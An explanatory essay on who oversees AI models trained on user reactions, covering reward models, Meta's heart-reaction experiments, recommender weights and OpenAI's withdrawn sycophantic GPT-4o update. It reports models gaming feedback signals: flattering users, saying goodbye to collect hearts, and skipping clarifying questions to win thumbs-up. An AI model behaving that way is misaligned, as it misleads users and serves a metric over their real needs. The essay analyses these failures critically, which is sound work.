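# Who is the overseer when user reactions train an AI model

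## How a reaction becomes a reward, and what an overseer does

A large language model is a program that continues a prompt with words that are likely to follow, based on the very large body of writing its developer trained it on. With only this training, a model reproduces both the good and the bad in that writing, so the companies that offer chatbots and coding assistants train it further on people's judgments of its answers. For some years those judgments came mainly from annotators, whom the company recruits, instructs and pays. Companies now also use ordinary users' behavior, such as whether they press thumbs-up, keep or undo an edit, or come back the next day.

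Training of either kind needs an overseer to set the standard the model must meet, judge its outputs by that standard, stop or correct the training when it goes wrong, and answer for the result. A small research team can do all of this itself. When the judgments come from millions of people who may not know they are judging, the tasks fall to different parties, and it is less clear whose intention the resulting model serves.

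### From a thumbs-down to a new version

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a cake recipe without nuts, gets one with almonds, and presses thumbs-down. The application logs the thumbs-down and the conversation that led to it, but not the reason, unless the user adds one.

Meta, which runs chatbots inside Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, has published two unusually detailed accounts of what can happen after a user reacts. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a version of the Meta AI chatbot on heart reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved its AI characters for social chat over 15 versions and tested predictors for hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and other signals. The procedure is the same for a heart and a thumbs-down, except that the developer wants more hearts and fewer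 thumbs-downs.

Only about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages received a heart, so Han and colleagues raised the share to 10 percent in a training set of a million examples. Each example consisted of up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the chatbot's answer, and a label of 1 if the answer received a heart or 0 if it didn't. A 0 could mean that the user hated the answer, liked it but didn't react, or had stopped using the app.

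Next, the developer chooses which data to keep. Nie and colleagues remove material that raises privacy or safety concerns, thin out near-duplicates, cap any one character at 3 percent of the sample and reserve at least 10 percent for the first turns of conversations. Han and colleagues did little filtering. They noticed that users seldom reward a refusal, even a proper one. They tried to filter out such cases, but gained little, so they used a separate safety score to correct for the problem. The developer therefore decides whether a user's displeasure at a justified refusal counts, either when filtering the data or later, when weighing one score against another.

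A reward model then turns the records into a score for answers that no user has yet seen. How it does so depends on the form of the feedback. If someone has compared two answers to the same prompt, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

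Here $x$ is everything the chatbot had in front of it, meaning its instructions and the conversation so far. The chosen answer is $y_c$, the rejected one is $y_r$, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The reward model gives an answer $y$ the score $r_\theta(x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number $z$ into the range between 0 and 1, so that the formula yields a probability; $e$ is the constant 2.718. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the following loss as small as possible across all the comparisons:

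$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability is 50 percent and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, the probability is 73 percent and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27 percent and the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the loss, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer people chose.

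A lone thumbs-down offers no second answer to compare. For a single reaction the developer trains a classifier, which predicts whether the reaction will occur:

$$L = -\big[\, s \log \sigma(u_\theta(x, y)) + (1 - s) \log\big(1 - \sigma(u_\theta(x, y))\big) \big]$$

The label $s$ is 1 if the user gave the reaction and 0 if not, $u_\theta(x, y)$ is the classifier's raw score for answer $y$ in context $x$, and $\sigma(u_\theta(x, y))$ is the predicted probability. If the classifier predicts a 10 percent chance of a thumbs-down, the loss is 2.30 if the user gives one and 0.11 if not.

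Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so anything that depends on the prompt alone cancels out. Nothing cancels in the classifier, because it learns from answers given to different people in different conversations. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied so much between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images, that a classifier could do well by recognising the type and ignoring the quality of the answer. Comparisons are an imperfect guide too. Their best preference model agreed with annotators on about 75 percent of comparisons from logged conversations and 65 percent from live ones, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

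The developer then uses the score to train the chatbot. In the runs that Han and colleagues describe, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and the researchers adjusted it to make the answer that the reward model scored highest more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting version. They repeated this for about 10,000 steps. The reward also included scores for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, from two other reward models that the team had trained on annotators' comparisons. The heart score had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one.

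The company then ran an A/B test, randomly assigning users to one of the three versions. The baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million answers, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. Helpfulness scores from the annotator-trained reward model fell by 4 percent in the moderate version and 16 percent in the aggressive one. The aggressive version had also begun to say goodbye when there was no reason to, because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation.

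Somebody then has to decide whether 28 percent more hearts are worth 16 percent less helpfulness, which can't be decided by counting hearts. Han and colleagues judged that the moderate version struck the better balance. For releases in general, they suggest checking the predicted heart rate alongside tests of helpfulness, factuality and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a similar mix of checks for ChatGPT: automated evaluations, safety tests, hands-on trials by the company's own experts and a small A/B test.

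### Explicit and implicit feedback

A thumbs-down is explicit feedback, because the user gives it as a judgment. Much of the feedback developers record is implicit, meaning that they infer a judgment from behaviour that had some other purpose. Nie and colleagues found that one of the most reliable signals was whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. The user sends that message to continue the conversation, and the developer interprets it as approval.

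Explicit and implicit feedback are not always easy to tell apart. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for judgments in users' own words. After removing non-English and offensive material from 300 chatbot conversations, they found feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. Users repeated or rephrased their request 37 times, asked for clarification 24 times, and pointed out an error 31 times, 18 of them with a correction. They expressed satisfaction only 9 times. Don-Yehiya and colleagues class a rephrased request as explicit because the cue is in the text. It is implicit if judged by the user's purpose, since someone who asks again wants an answer and is not rating the last one. When the researchers had a language model search for feedback, it found 58 of the 101 cases they had identified by hand, along with 76 passages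 they had not counted. A developer that trains on feedback gathered this way therefore relies on one model to interpret users' reactions to another.

Some recent methods don't use a reward model. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's follow-up message instead. A chatbot often answers better after seeing the user's objection, so the method trains it towards the answers it gives with the follow-up in view. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses edits. Its system suggests code to programmers at Tencent Cloud, waits until the programmer has moved to another part of the file or another file, and treats the code now at the place of the suggestion as the correct answer. A second language model trims that code to the length of a suggestion. The acceptance rate for the system's suggestions rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent.

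Such an edit gives far more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down because it provides a better answer as well as a judgment of the original. The programmer also has to deal with the consequences of the code, which is why Dong and colleagues call users "accountable stakeholders". But the programmer is accountable for the software and has not agreed to anything about the model that later learns from the edit.

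### Reward, filter and release test

Reactions can influence a model's training in three ways, and a developer that prevents one may leave the others in place. One is as a reward. Training on the heart score above, for example, pushes the model directly towards answers that should earn more hearts. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data this way in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model had become too eager to please.

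User reactions can also help filter training data. Nie and colleagues regularly collected new prompts from user traffic, had a model write several candidate answers to each, and kept the highest-scoring answer if it passed a threshold. The next version of the model was trained to imitate the kept answers. Predictors of a thumbs-up and of a continued conversation helped rank the candidates. The paper's overview of the method still lists these predictors as auxiliary rewards, but its results section states that the team kept them out of reinforcement learning because they were too easy to exploit. For example, users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so a model rewarded for thumbs-ups learns not to ask. Filtering limits the damage because it can only select among answers that existing models already produce, though users' predicted reactions still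 help determine which of those answers the next model imitates.

The remaining route is the A/B test, which can shape a model even if no user reaction is ever used in training. A developer might train only on annotators' judgments, but prepare two candidate versions every month and release the one that more users return to. Each choice between two candidates conveys at most one bit of information, far less than a million logged hearts. After a few dozen releases, however, the model has been repeatedly selected for return visits, even if nobody ever wrote down that aim.

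Nie and colleagues define their goal as greater engagement, which they measure in week-long tests with about 10 percent of traffic on the new version and 10 percent on the old. They track "breadth", the average share of periods in which a user engaged at all, and "depth", the average amount of engagement among those who did. Seven of the eight versions they released after launch raised both. The team used the tests to choose between training methods as well as finished models. They switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm after it had raised breadth by 1.52 percent.

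The team's reward model, trained on annotators' comparisons, preferred their twelfth version to its predecessor in 70.7 percent of cases on user traffic, but in the A/B test depth fell by 2.9 percent. The team concluded that the reward model had misled them, and from then on treated a win rate above 65 percent as a warning. Someone who looked only at the training data would have taken the annotators for the judges, but the team used their rankings to estimate engagement, and relied on the measurement when the two disagreed.

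### Annotators, recommender systems and deployed models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, began with small groups of raters close to the researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reviews the landmark papers, the best known of which describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI presented in 2022. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions, answered annotators' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. They acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The same year, a team at Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and chose them for the quality of their conversations instead of their agreement with the researchers.

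*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt by Meta to learn from the public. The researchers used conversations that adults in the United States had held with a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website to train its successor, BlenderBot 3x. Users liked about 2 percent of the chatbot's messages and disliked about 2 percent. When they pressed thumbs-down, they could pick a reason from a short menu. The researchers did not assume these marks were reliable, because more than a quarter of the conversations contained a good deal of toxic or hostile material. They had three crowdworkers grade each message in a sample and used the majority grade.

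The crowdworkers rated 90 percent of the liked messages good, compared with 83 percent of those without a reaction. They also approved of 53 percent of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical. Those users may have been careless or mischievous, or they may have applied a different standard. Xu and colleagues used both sources to build their reward model, but they had the crowdworkers check the users and not the reverse. The crowdworkers rated 94.4 percent of the resulting chatbot's responses good, up from 85.3 percent.

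Recommender systems have learned from reactions for much longer. They keep learning as new clicks come in, and no annotator stands between the user and the ranking. The social network X, formerly Twitter, released the code behind its main feed in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). According to X, a model predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, and the feed ranks posts by a weighted combination of the predictions:

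$$\text{score}(\text{post}) = \sum_i w_i \, P_i$$

$P_i$ is the predicted probability that this user will take action $i$, such as liking, replying to or sharing the post, or blocking its author. The weight $w_i$ is how much the company values that action, and is negative for unwelcome ones like a block. $\Sigma$ means that the system adds up the products over all actions.

The system learns the probabilities from users' behaviour, but the company sets the weights, which make a large difference. When Twitter first published its weights in March 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a like counted half as much as a retweet, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The company soon revised the file, and platforms often adjust such weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its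 algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out. The weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 in Meta's heart experiment serve the same purpose. One difference is that a recommender system makes separate predictions for each user and chooses among other people's posts, whereas an update to a chatbot usually changes what the model writes for everyone.

Coding assistants have come closest to updating as quickly as the recommender. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company Cursor can release a new version of its model as often as every five hours.

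| | RLHF with paid annotators | Recommender system | Chat or coding model tuned on deployment feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Developer, through written guidelines | Platform, through its choice of actions and weights | Developer, through its choice of reactions and weights |
| Who judges | Annotators whom the developer recruits | Users, mostly through behaviour | Users, through marks and behaviour; often annotators too |
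| Instructions to the judges | Guidelines, worked examples, answers to questions | None | None, apart from the label on a button |
| Checks on the judgments | Agreement with the developer or with other annotators | Later behaviour, against the prediction | Filters, annotators, automated tests, A/B tests |
| Who can stop the training | Developer | Platform | Developer |
| Who answers for the result | Developer | Platform, within limits that the law sets | Developer, as OpenAI accepts for ChatGPT; users have taken on no such duty |

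In every column, the company sets the standard and can stop the training, but its relation to the judges changes from left to right. Annotators know that they are being asked for a judgment and by what criteria, and the company can ask about a strange rating or dismiss the person who gave it. Users haven't agreed to judge well, and the company can't train or question them in the same way.

Han and colleagues go further and write that "the user feedback reward signal is defined by users, not by researchers". Users do decide which messages get a heart, but the company had already chosen which of their actions would count. Its researchers picked hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts were more strongly associated with users staying on. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of messages with a heart on the first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds that a user was still active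 in the second week, compared with 5 percent for the same rise in thumbs-up.

### Aligned with whom

Researchers call a model intent-aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, whether or not it is competent enough to succeed. For example, a chatbot that tries to give a user a nut-free recipe but includes marzipan, because it does not know that marzipan contains almonds, is still intent-aligned with that user. A chatbot that aims only to get a thumbs-up is not intent-aligned with the user, even if its recipe is safe.

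Intent alignment is a relation between a model and a person, so calling a model intent-aligned is incomplete without naming that person. With paid annotators, there is at least an obvious candidate. The InstructGPT researchers named themselves, and one could have asked them whether a given answer was what they wanted.

A model trained on user reactions from deployment might serve any of several parties. It might serve the user who is typing now, but other people's reactions have already shaped its answers. Someone who wants a blunt answer may get a gushing one because thousands of earlier users put hearts on gushing answers. It might serve the users who reacted, but they wanted recipes, company or working code, and few of them can have had any view on how the model should treat strangers. Or it might serve the developer, who wanted satisfied users and treated hearts as a sign of satisfaction.

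The aggressive version in Meta's experiment fits none of these. A user who has just said hello does not want the chatbot to say goodbye, and Han and colleagues regarded the habit as a fault. The training had made the model better at earning heart reactions, but the rate of those reactions is only a measurement and has no wants for the model to satisfy.

The person in the definition could arguably be a group, since companies and committees have intentions. They have intentions because they have a procedure for deciding what they want and someone who can speak for them. A crowd of users has only the procedure the developer supplies by averaging their reactions, and whether that average counts as an intention is a separate question.

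### What a rater's judgment counts as

Even a named rater may speak in different capacities. Coyne distinguishes three, and argues that developers who confuse these capacities will choose the wrong people, check them by the wrong test and combine their answers in the wrong way.

Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They should then answer as the designers would. A developer using raters this way selects people who share its views, tests them against its own "gold standard" labels, treats disagreement as noise and follows the majority. It can overrule any rater, since the rating was only an estimate of its own opinion. InstructGPT is Coyne's clearest example of this approach.

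If raters provide evidence, a developer who disagrees with them has a reason to reconsider. How the developer should choose raters and combine their judgments depends on what the evidence is about. To find the correct dose of a medicine, the developer needs raters with relevant knowledge, and agreement among them is a good sign. Taking the majority verdict also makes sense, because if raters judge independently and each is right more often than wrong, a large group is more reliable than any one member. To find out whether a phrase offends a community, the developer needs a pool of raters that resembles the community, and agreement among them doesn't show how good they are as raters. If 60 percent find the phrase offensive and 40 percent do not, the developer needs to know that split, and recording only "offensive" would lose it.

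Finally, raters may hold authority. Their judgment then binds the developer because of who they are, whether or not it is correct, much as a vote does. Coyne sets two conditions: the raters must be a random or representative selection of the population, and the developer must consent to be bound. The developer should not use gold standards or agreement scores, because they would undo the independence on which the raters' authority rests. How to combine the ratings becomes a question of fairness, with majority rule as the usual starting point. One objection is that the developer sets up the process and so stays in charge. Coyne answers that governments also create independent agencies and then keep their distance from them.

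The choice can turn an ordinary technical step into a mistake. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare pairs of replies for how engaging they were. On pairs labeled by one randomly chosen annotator, a trained reward model was barely more accurate than an untrained one, at 60.2 percent against 59.0. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the trained model was 71.0 percent accurate and the untrained one 66.8. The team treated the unanimous pairs as ground truth and attributed the weak result on the others to noise. That is reasonable if one reply really is more engaging than the other, but if the annotators stand in for users with different tastes, the team should have measured their disagreement too.

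Coyne argues that the extension role leaves all responsibility with the developer, while the evidence and authority roles spread it by giving the developer some ground for deferring to others. This creates a temptation for a company to describe ratings as the views of experts or the public while selecting raters because they agree with it. The company then appears to share responsibility but keeps the power to decide.

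Coyne writes about annotators, but the same questions apply to users' reactions, and developers answer them inconsistently. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI explained that its principles come from the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, and that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings help teach the models to apply those principles. This account describes users as extending OpenAI's own judgment. But users don't have to read the Model Spec before rating a response, and a company that wanted to extend its own judgment would be unlikely to rely on people it had neither briefed nor tested.

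User reactions are better described as evidence. The edits in Dong and colleagues' system are good factual evidence, because the programmer knows the project and suffers if the code is wrong. Hearts are weaker evidence of what users prefer, because measuring that requires a sample that resembles the users. Users choose whether to leave a heart, and Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing.

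The users' claim to authority fails both of Coyne's conditions. Nobody chose the users at random, and the developers have not agreed to be bound by their reactions. OpenAI spoke of user feedback as evidence rather than a vote when it wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

Coyne advises splitting the rating task and choosing a role for each part. The developer may decide on tone by its own taste, experts should settle medical facts, a cross-section of the community should supply the evidence on what is offensive, and raters with authority should handle political controversies. Paid annotators can work this way because the developer can ask them separate questions. A user's thumbs-down on the almond cake answer is a single rating of its ingredients, tone and length. BlenderBot's menu of reasons was a modest attempt to separate them, but it depended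 on users being willing to fill it in.

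## The view that the developer is the overseer

The simplest answer is that the company that trains the model on user reactions is its overseer. The company decides which reactions to record, how much each counts in the reward, and whether the new model is fit to release. Users have no part in those decisions, and if they dislike the new model, they can only give it another thumbs-down.

Meta's experiment compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight researchers gave the heart score, and one of them began saying goodbye at odd moments. This alone is weaker evidence of the developer's control than it seems, because hearts from different users, at the same weight, would also have changed the chatbot. The stronger evidence is that Meta's researchers knew about the weight and could try several values, compare the results and pick one, while a user who leaves a heart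 does not know that it has a weight.

Developers describe their work similarly. After withdrawing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that "the set of reward signals, and their relative weighting, shapes the behavior" that comes out of training. Whether users like an answer is one of several signals, alongside whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe. Similarly, a film studio that reshoots an ending after a test screening still made the film, even if the audience's scorecards were the only reason for the new ending.

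### Hilbert's layers of intention

Hilbert (2026) turns this thought into a theory of who should answer for what an AI system does. Hilbert is a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, and published the article, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, in PNAS in October. It starts from the technical point that a machine-learning system cannot begin to learn until somebody has given it an objective. Hilbert then divides the making and use of the system into five layers, each with its own human decisions.

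Layer 0 is the objective, which Hilbert attributes to the developer and its investors. In Meta's experiment, the objective was the weighted sum of the helpfulness, safety and heart scores.

Layer 1 is training. The developer selects the data, designs the model and uses human judgments to reward some answers over others.

Layer 2 is deployment. The company that offers the product, which may not have trained the model, writes the model's standing instructions, chooses the product's audience, and decides which safeguards to include.

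Layer 3 is use, meaning the prompts that people type, including deliberate attempts to get something harmful out of the model.

Layer 4 is the duty of care after release, which means watching for harm and acting on it. Hilbert assigns this duty to users and operators in the table of layers, but argues elsewhere in the article that companies must monitor their systems and respond to harms as they emerge.

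Since people make deliberate choices at every layer, Hilbert concludes that someone is always responsible. How responsible they are depends on how specifically they intended the output and how well they could foresee the harm. In Hilbert's dice example, a manufacturer that makes a die with only one possible result intends that result, while one that makes a fair die intends the spread of results but no particular roll. Suppose, adapting the example slightly, that rolling five sixes in a row would injure the person rolling. The chance of that in five rolls is one in 7,776, so any one buyer who rolls five times will almost certainly be fine. But if a million buyers each roll five times, about 129 will be injured. The manufacturer could have calculated that number before selling any dice, without knowing who would be injured.

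A language model samples its output from an enormous number of possibilities, and its developer shaped the odds. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert calculates that this comes to 630,000 of its 900 million weekly users. The figure doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot made worse, since some people in any population of that size will be ill. But a developer can expect to reach vulnerable people every week and has to design for them.

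Hilbert grades blame on a scale borrowed from criminal law, which runs down from purpose through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. A company is liable for a sentence it did not intend if its deliberate decisions made that category of output a foreseeable risk of running the system. Hilbert would ask of each party whether the decision was theirs, whether it caused a harm they could have foreseen, and what share of the fault they therefore bear.

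Hilbert allows one exception, a system able to replace its own objective with one not derived from any human's, and holds that no such system exists. Having one model reward another, as Meta did, adds steps to the process, but the objective still comes from human decisions.

The article does not discuss users whose reactions train the next version. It places users at layer 3, as people who type prompts, although their thumbs and hearts take effect at layer 1. Under Hilbert's own test, they would bear a very small share of the responsibility. Someone who put a heart on a kind message in March did not intend to influence what the chatbot would write to a stranger in May, and could not have predicted it.

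Hilbert has a stake in the subject, because Hilbert has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI. The article's acknowledgments also include a lawyer who represents thousands of people suing social media companies. These ties are a reason to check the theory against a case where the company's own account is on record.

### A version called HH

OpenAI was training GPT-4o on its users' choices well before the update it withdrew. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side and recorded which they preferred. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization", according to the Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. One person who had worked on GPT-4o described the procedure as training a model to share users' preferences, after which "you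 can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score". Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this data were hardly better than others on the company's tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between answers from two models. Some employees warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

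OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions of the April 2025 ChatGPT update. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe how the company chose among them, drawing on the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The company kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested them on some of its users. One version, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

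OpenAI had changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, added fresher data, and included thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which until then had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers show how adding one signal can weaken another. Let the reward for an answer be

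$$R = (1 - w)\, r_{\text{main}} + w\, r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

where $r_{\text{main}}$ is the score from the main signal, $r_{\text{thumbs}}$ is the score from the thumbs data, and $w$ is the share of the reward that comes from thumbs. Suppose that an honest answer scores 1 point more than a flattering one on the main signal and 2 points less on the thumbs signal. The honest answer then leads by $(1 - w) - 2w = 1 - 3w$. If $w$ is 0.2, it leads by 0.4 and training favors honesty. If $w$ is 0.4, it trails by 0.2 and training favors flattery, although nobody has touched the main signal and it still scores flattery lower. The order flips when $w$ passes one third. Other changes that dilute the main signal would have the same effect, so a team that tests each one separately can miss the point at which they add up.

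People inside the company gave somewhat different explanations. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that analyzed HH found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, who said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. It also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, who blamed unintended effects of the system message, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. In Hilbert's scheme, the weighting belongs to the objective and training layers and the system message to the deployment layer, all of which OpenAI controlled.

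The results of OpenAI's automated tests before launch generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The remaining check was the "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it behaves as the company wants. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, reported that HH felt off.

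Accounts differ on what the team reported. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never made it into the formal test results. Either way, managers relied on good numbers despite the experts' unease.

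OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately about unearned flattery. When one user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, the chatbot answered that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday the company changed the system message to limit the damage, and on Monday, April 28, it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and accepted responsibility for interpreting users' feedback correctly.

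OpenAI released HH on Friday because of favorable data from users, and moved to withdraw it by Sunday because of users' complaints. Each time, its employees decided which evidence to believe.

OpenAI's choice of replacement also suggests that the company was in charge. It went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, and told the public that it gave "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of the versions Sam Altman, the chief executive, was referring to when he wrote that recent updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". The company kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI itself decided how much flattery to accept in exchange for those gains, which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could not have determined.

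### Back to user signals

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, after focusing too much on short-term feedback. In its fuller account, it committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. It also adjusted training to keep user signals from becoming too powerful, according to Low's repost of the Journal article.

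The next model, GPT-5, arrived in August 2025 and was less effusive. Many users disliked it, some because they felt they had lost a friend, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

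Altman's own memo followed in December, declaring a "code red" and telling employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). A person who had worked on GPT-4o told the reporters that the earlier reliance on such signals had produced a "'wow' bump" in daily use, much larger than a statistically significant increase. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now have the benefits. A spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing.

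"Better use" of user reactions could mean giving them more weight, filtering out careless ones, or waiting to see whether users still approve a month later. But one example Altman gave of what he wanted was first place on rankings such as LM Arena, which measures which of two answers people prefer on the spot. The memo supports the view that the developer is in charge, because it shows a chief executive deciding how much the reactions of hundreds of millions of people should matter.

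The company can also overrule the users who are most attached to a model. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. Some of them protested that newer models could not replace it, but they had no vote in the decision.

Hilbert also cites KORA, a child-safety benchmark, as evidence of the developer's control. On its test for emotional grooming and manipulation, where a higher score is safer, GPT-4o scored 8 percent, GPT-5.2 scored 90 percent and the later GPT-5.4 scored 77 percent. Hilbert attributes such differences to business choices. The fall from 90 to 77 suggests that safety on this measure depends on more than better technology, but the scores do not show what part user signals played in either change.

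OpenAI says publicly that it wants "healthy" engagement. A spokesperson told the Times that the company watches whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, commits OpenAI to shaping its models for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does users no good. *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that OpenAI executives told staff in December 2026 to treat revenue growth as their "North Star" before a planned stock market listing. The company can pursue both aims without contradiction, because a sales target for employees is not a reward signal for a model. But the people who choose the weights now have a strong reason to prefer whatever sells, and they must also keep the March commitment.

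### What a written standard adds

If user reactions had been OpenAI's only standard, the HH update would have been a success. The company could call it a failure because it had already written down a different standard. When the update came out, Fortune pointed out that it contradicted the Model Spec, in which OpenAI had written that "the assistant exists to help the user, not flatter them". Outsiders could therefore judge the update by OpenAI's own standard without having to argue about taste.

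In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. Its models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, help people decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values because instructions will not cover every situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains models to respect them; businesses that build on the models direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and the business.

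Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found this hierarchy largely unchanged. The Spec is still the only source of "root-level" rules, the highest rank, and users can set aside lower-ranking principles by asking. The hierarchy ranks instructions, such as a user's "be blunt with me", which carries some authority over the next answer. A thumbs-up is not an instruction, so it gives users only as much authority over the next model as OpenAI chooses to grant.

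In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and equally against one that privately decides what people "really" want. OpenAI says the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant facts or to more time for thought, and bring these up where appropriate, while leaving the decision to the user. For the soggy cereal café, the model would ask who would pay for soggy cereal, then help with the business plan if the user still wanted one. Many users might have liked that answer less than "has potential", so a developer that trains on their reactions needs some other signal to reward it.

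Anthropic writes a constitution for its Claude models, just as OpenAI writes the Spec. Mowshowitz describes the constitution as concerned with character and virtue, whereas the Spec consists of principles and rules of action.

A written standard affects a model only once someone builds it into rewards and tests. In April 2025 OpenAI had a rule against flattery but no test for it among its launch checks, whereas Anthropic had developed one in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries note. OpenAI now measures how far its models comply with the Spec, and its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The Spec's October revision also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz objects that the cuts included sections on loving humanity and being curious, which are more than matters of style. The cuts are also a concern because HH's problems were largely in its tone, and a company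 that writes less about tone may leave more of it to its training signals, including users' reactions.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen the flattery

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to build a flatterer. The company wanted a capable, well-liked model, and each change tested well by itself. The fault appeared when engineers combined the changes. If a person must intend a behavior to be responsible for it, then no one was responsible for HH's flattery, and the case is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

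Hilbert answers that a developer can be responsible for a particular output without having intended or predicted it. No engineer could have predicted praise for soggy cereal, but flattery in general was predictable, and several people had predicted it. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and employees had warned about overusing user signals. OpenAI acknowledged that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The Spec helps OpenAI identify a failure, but because it forbids the behavior in writing, it is also evidence that the company saw this kind of failure coming.

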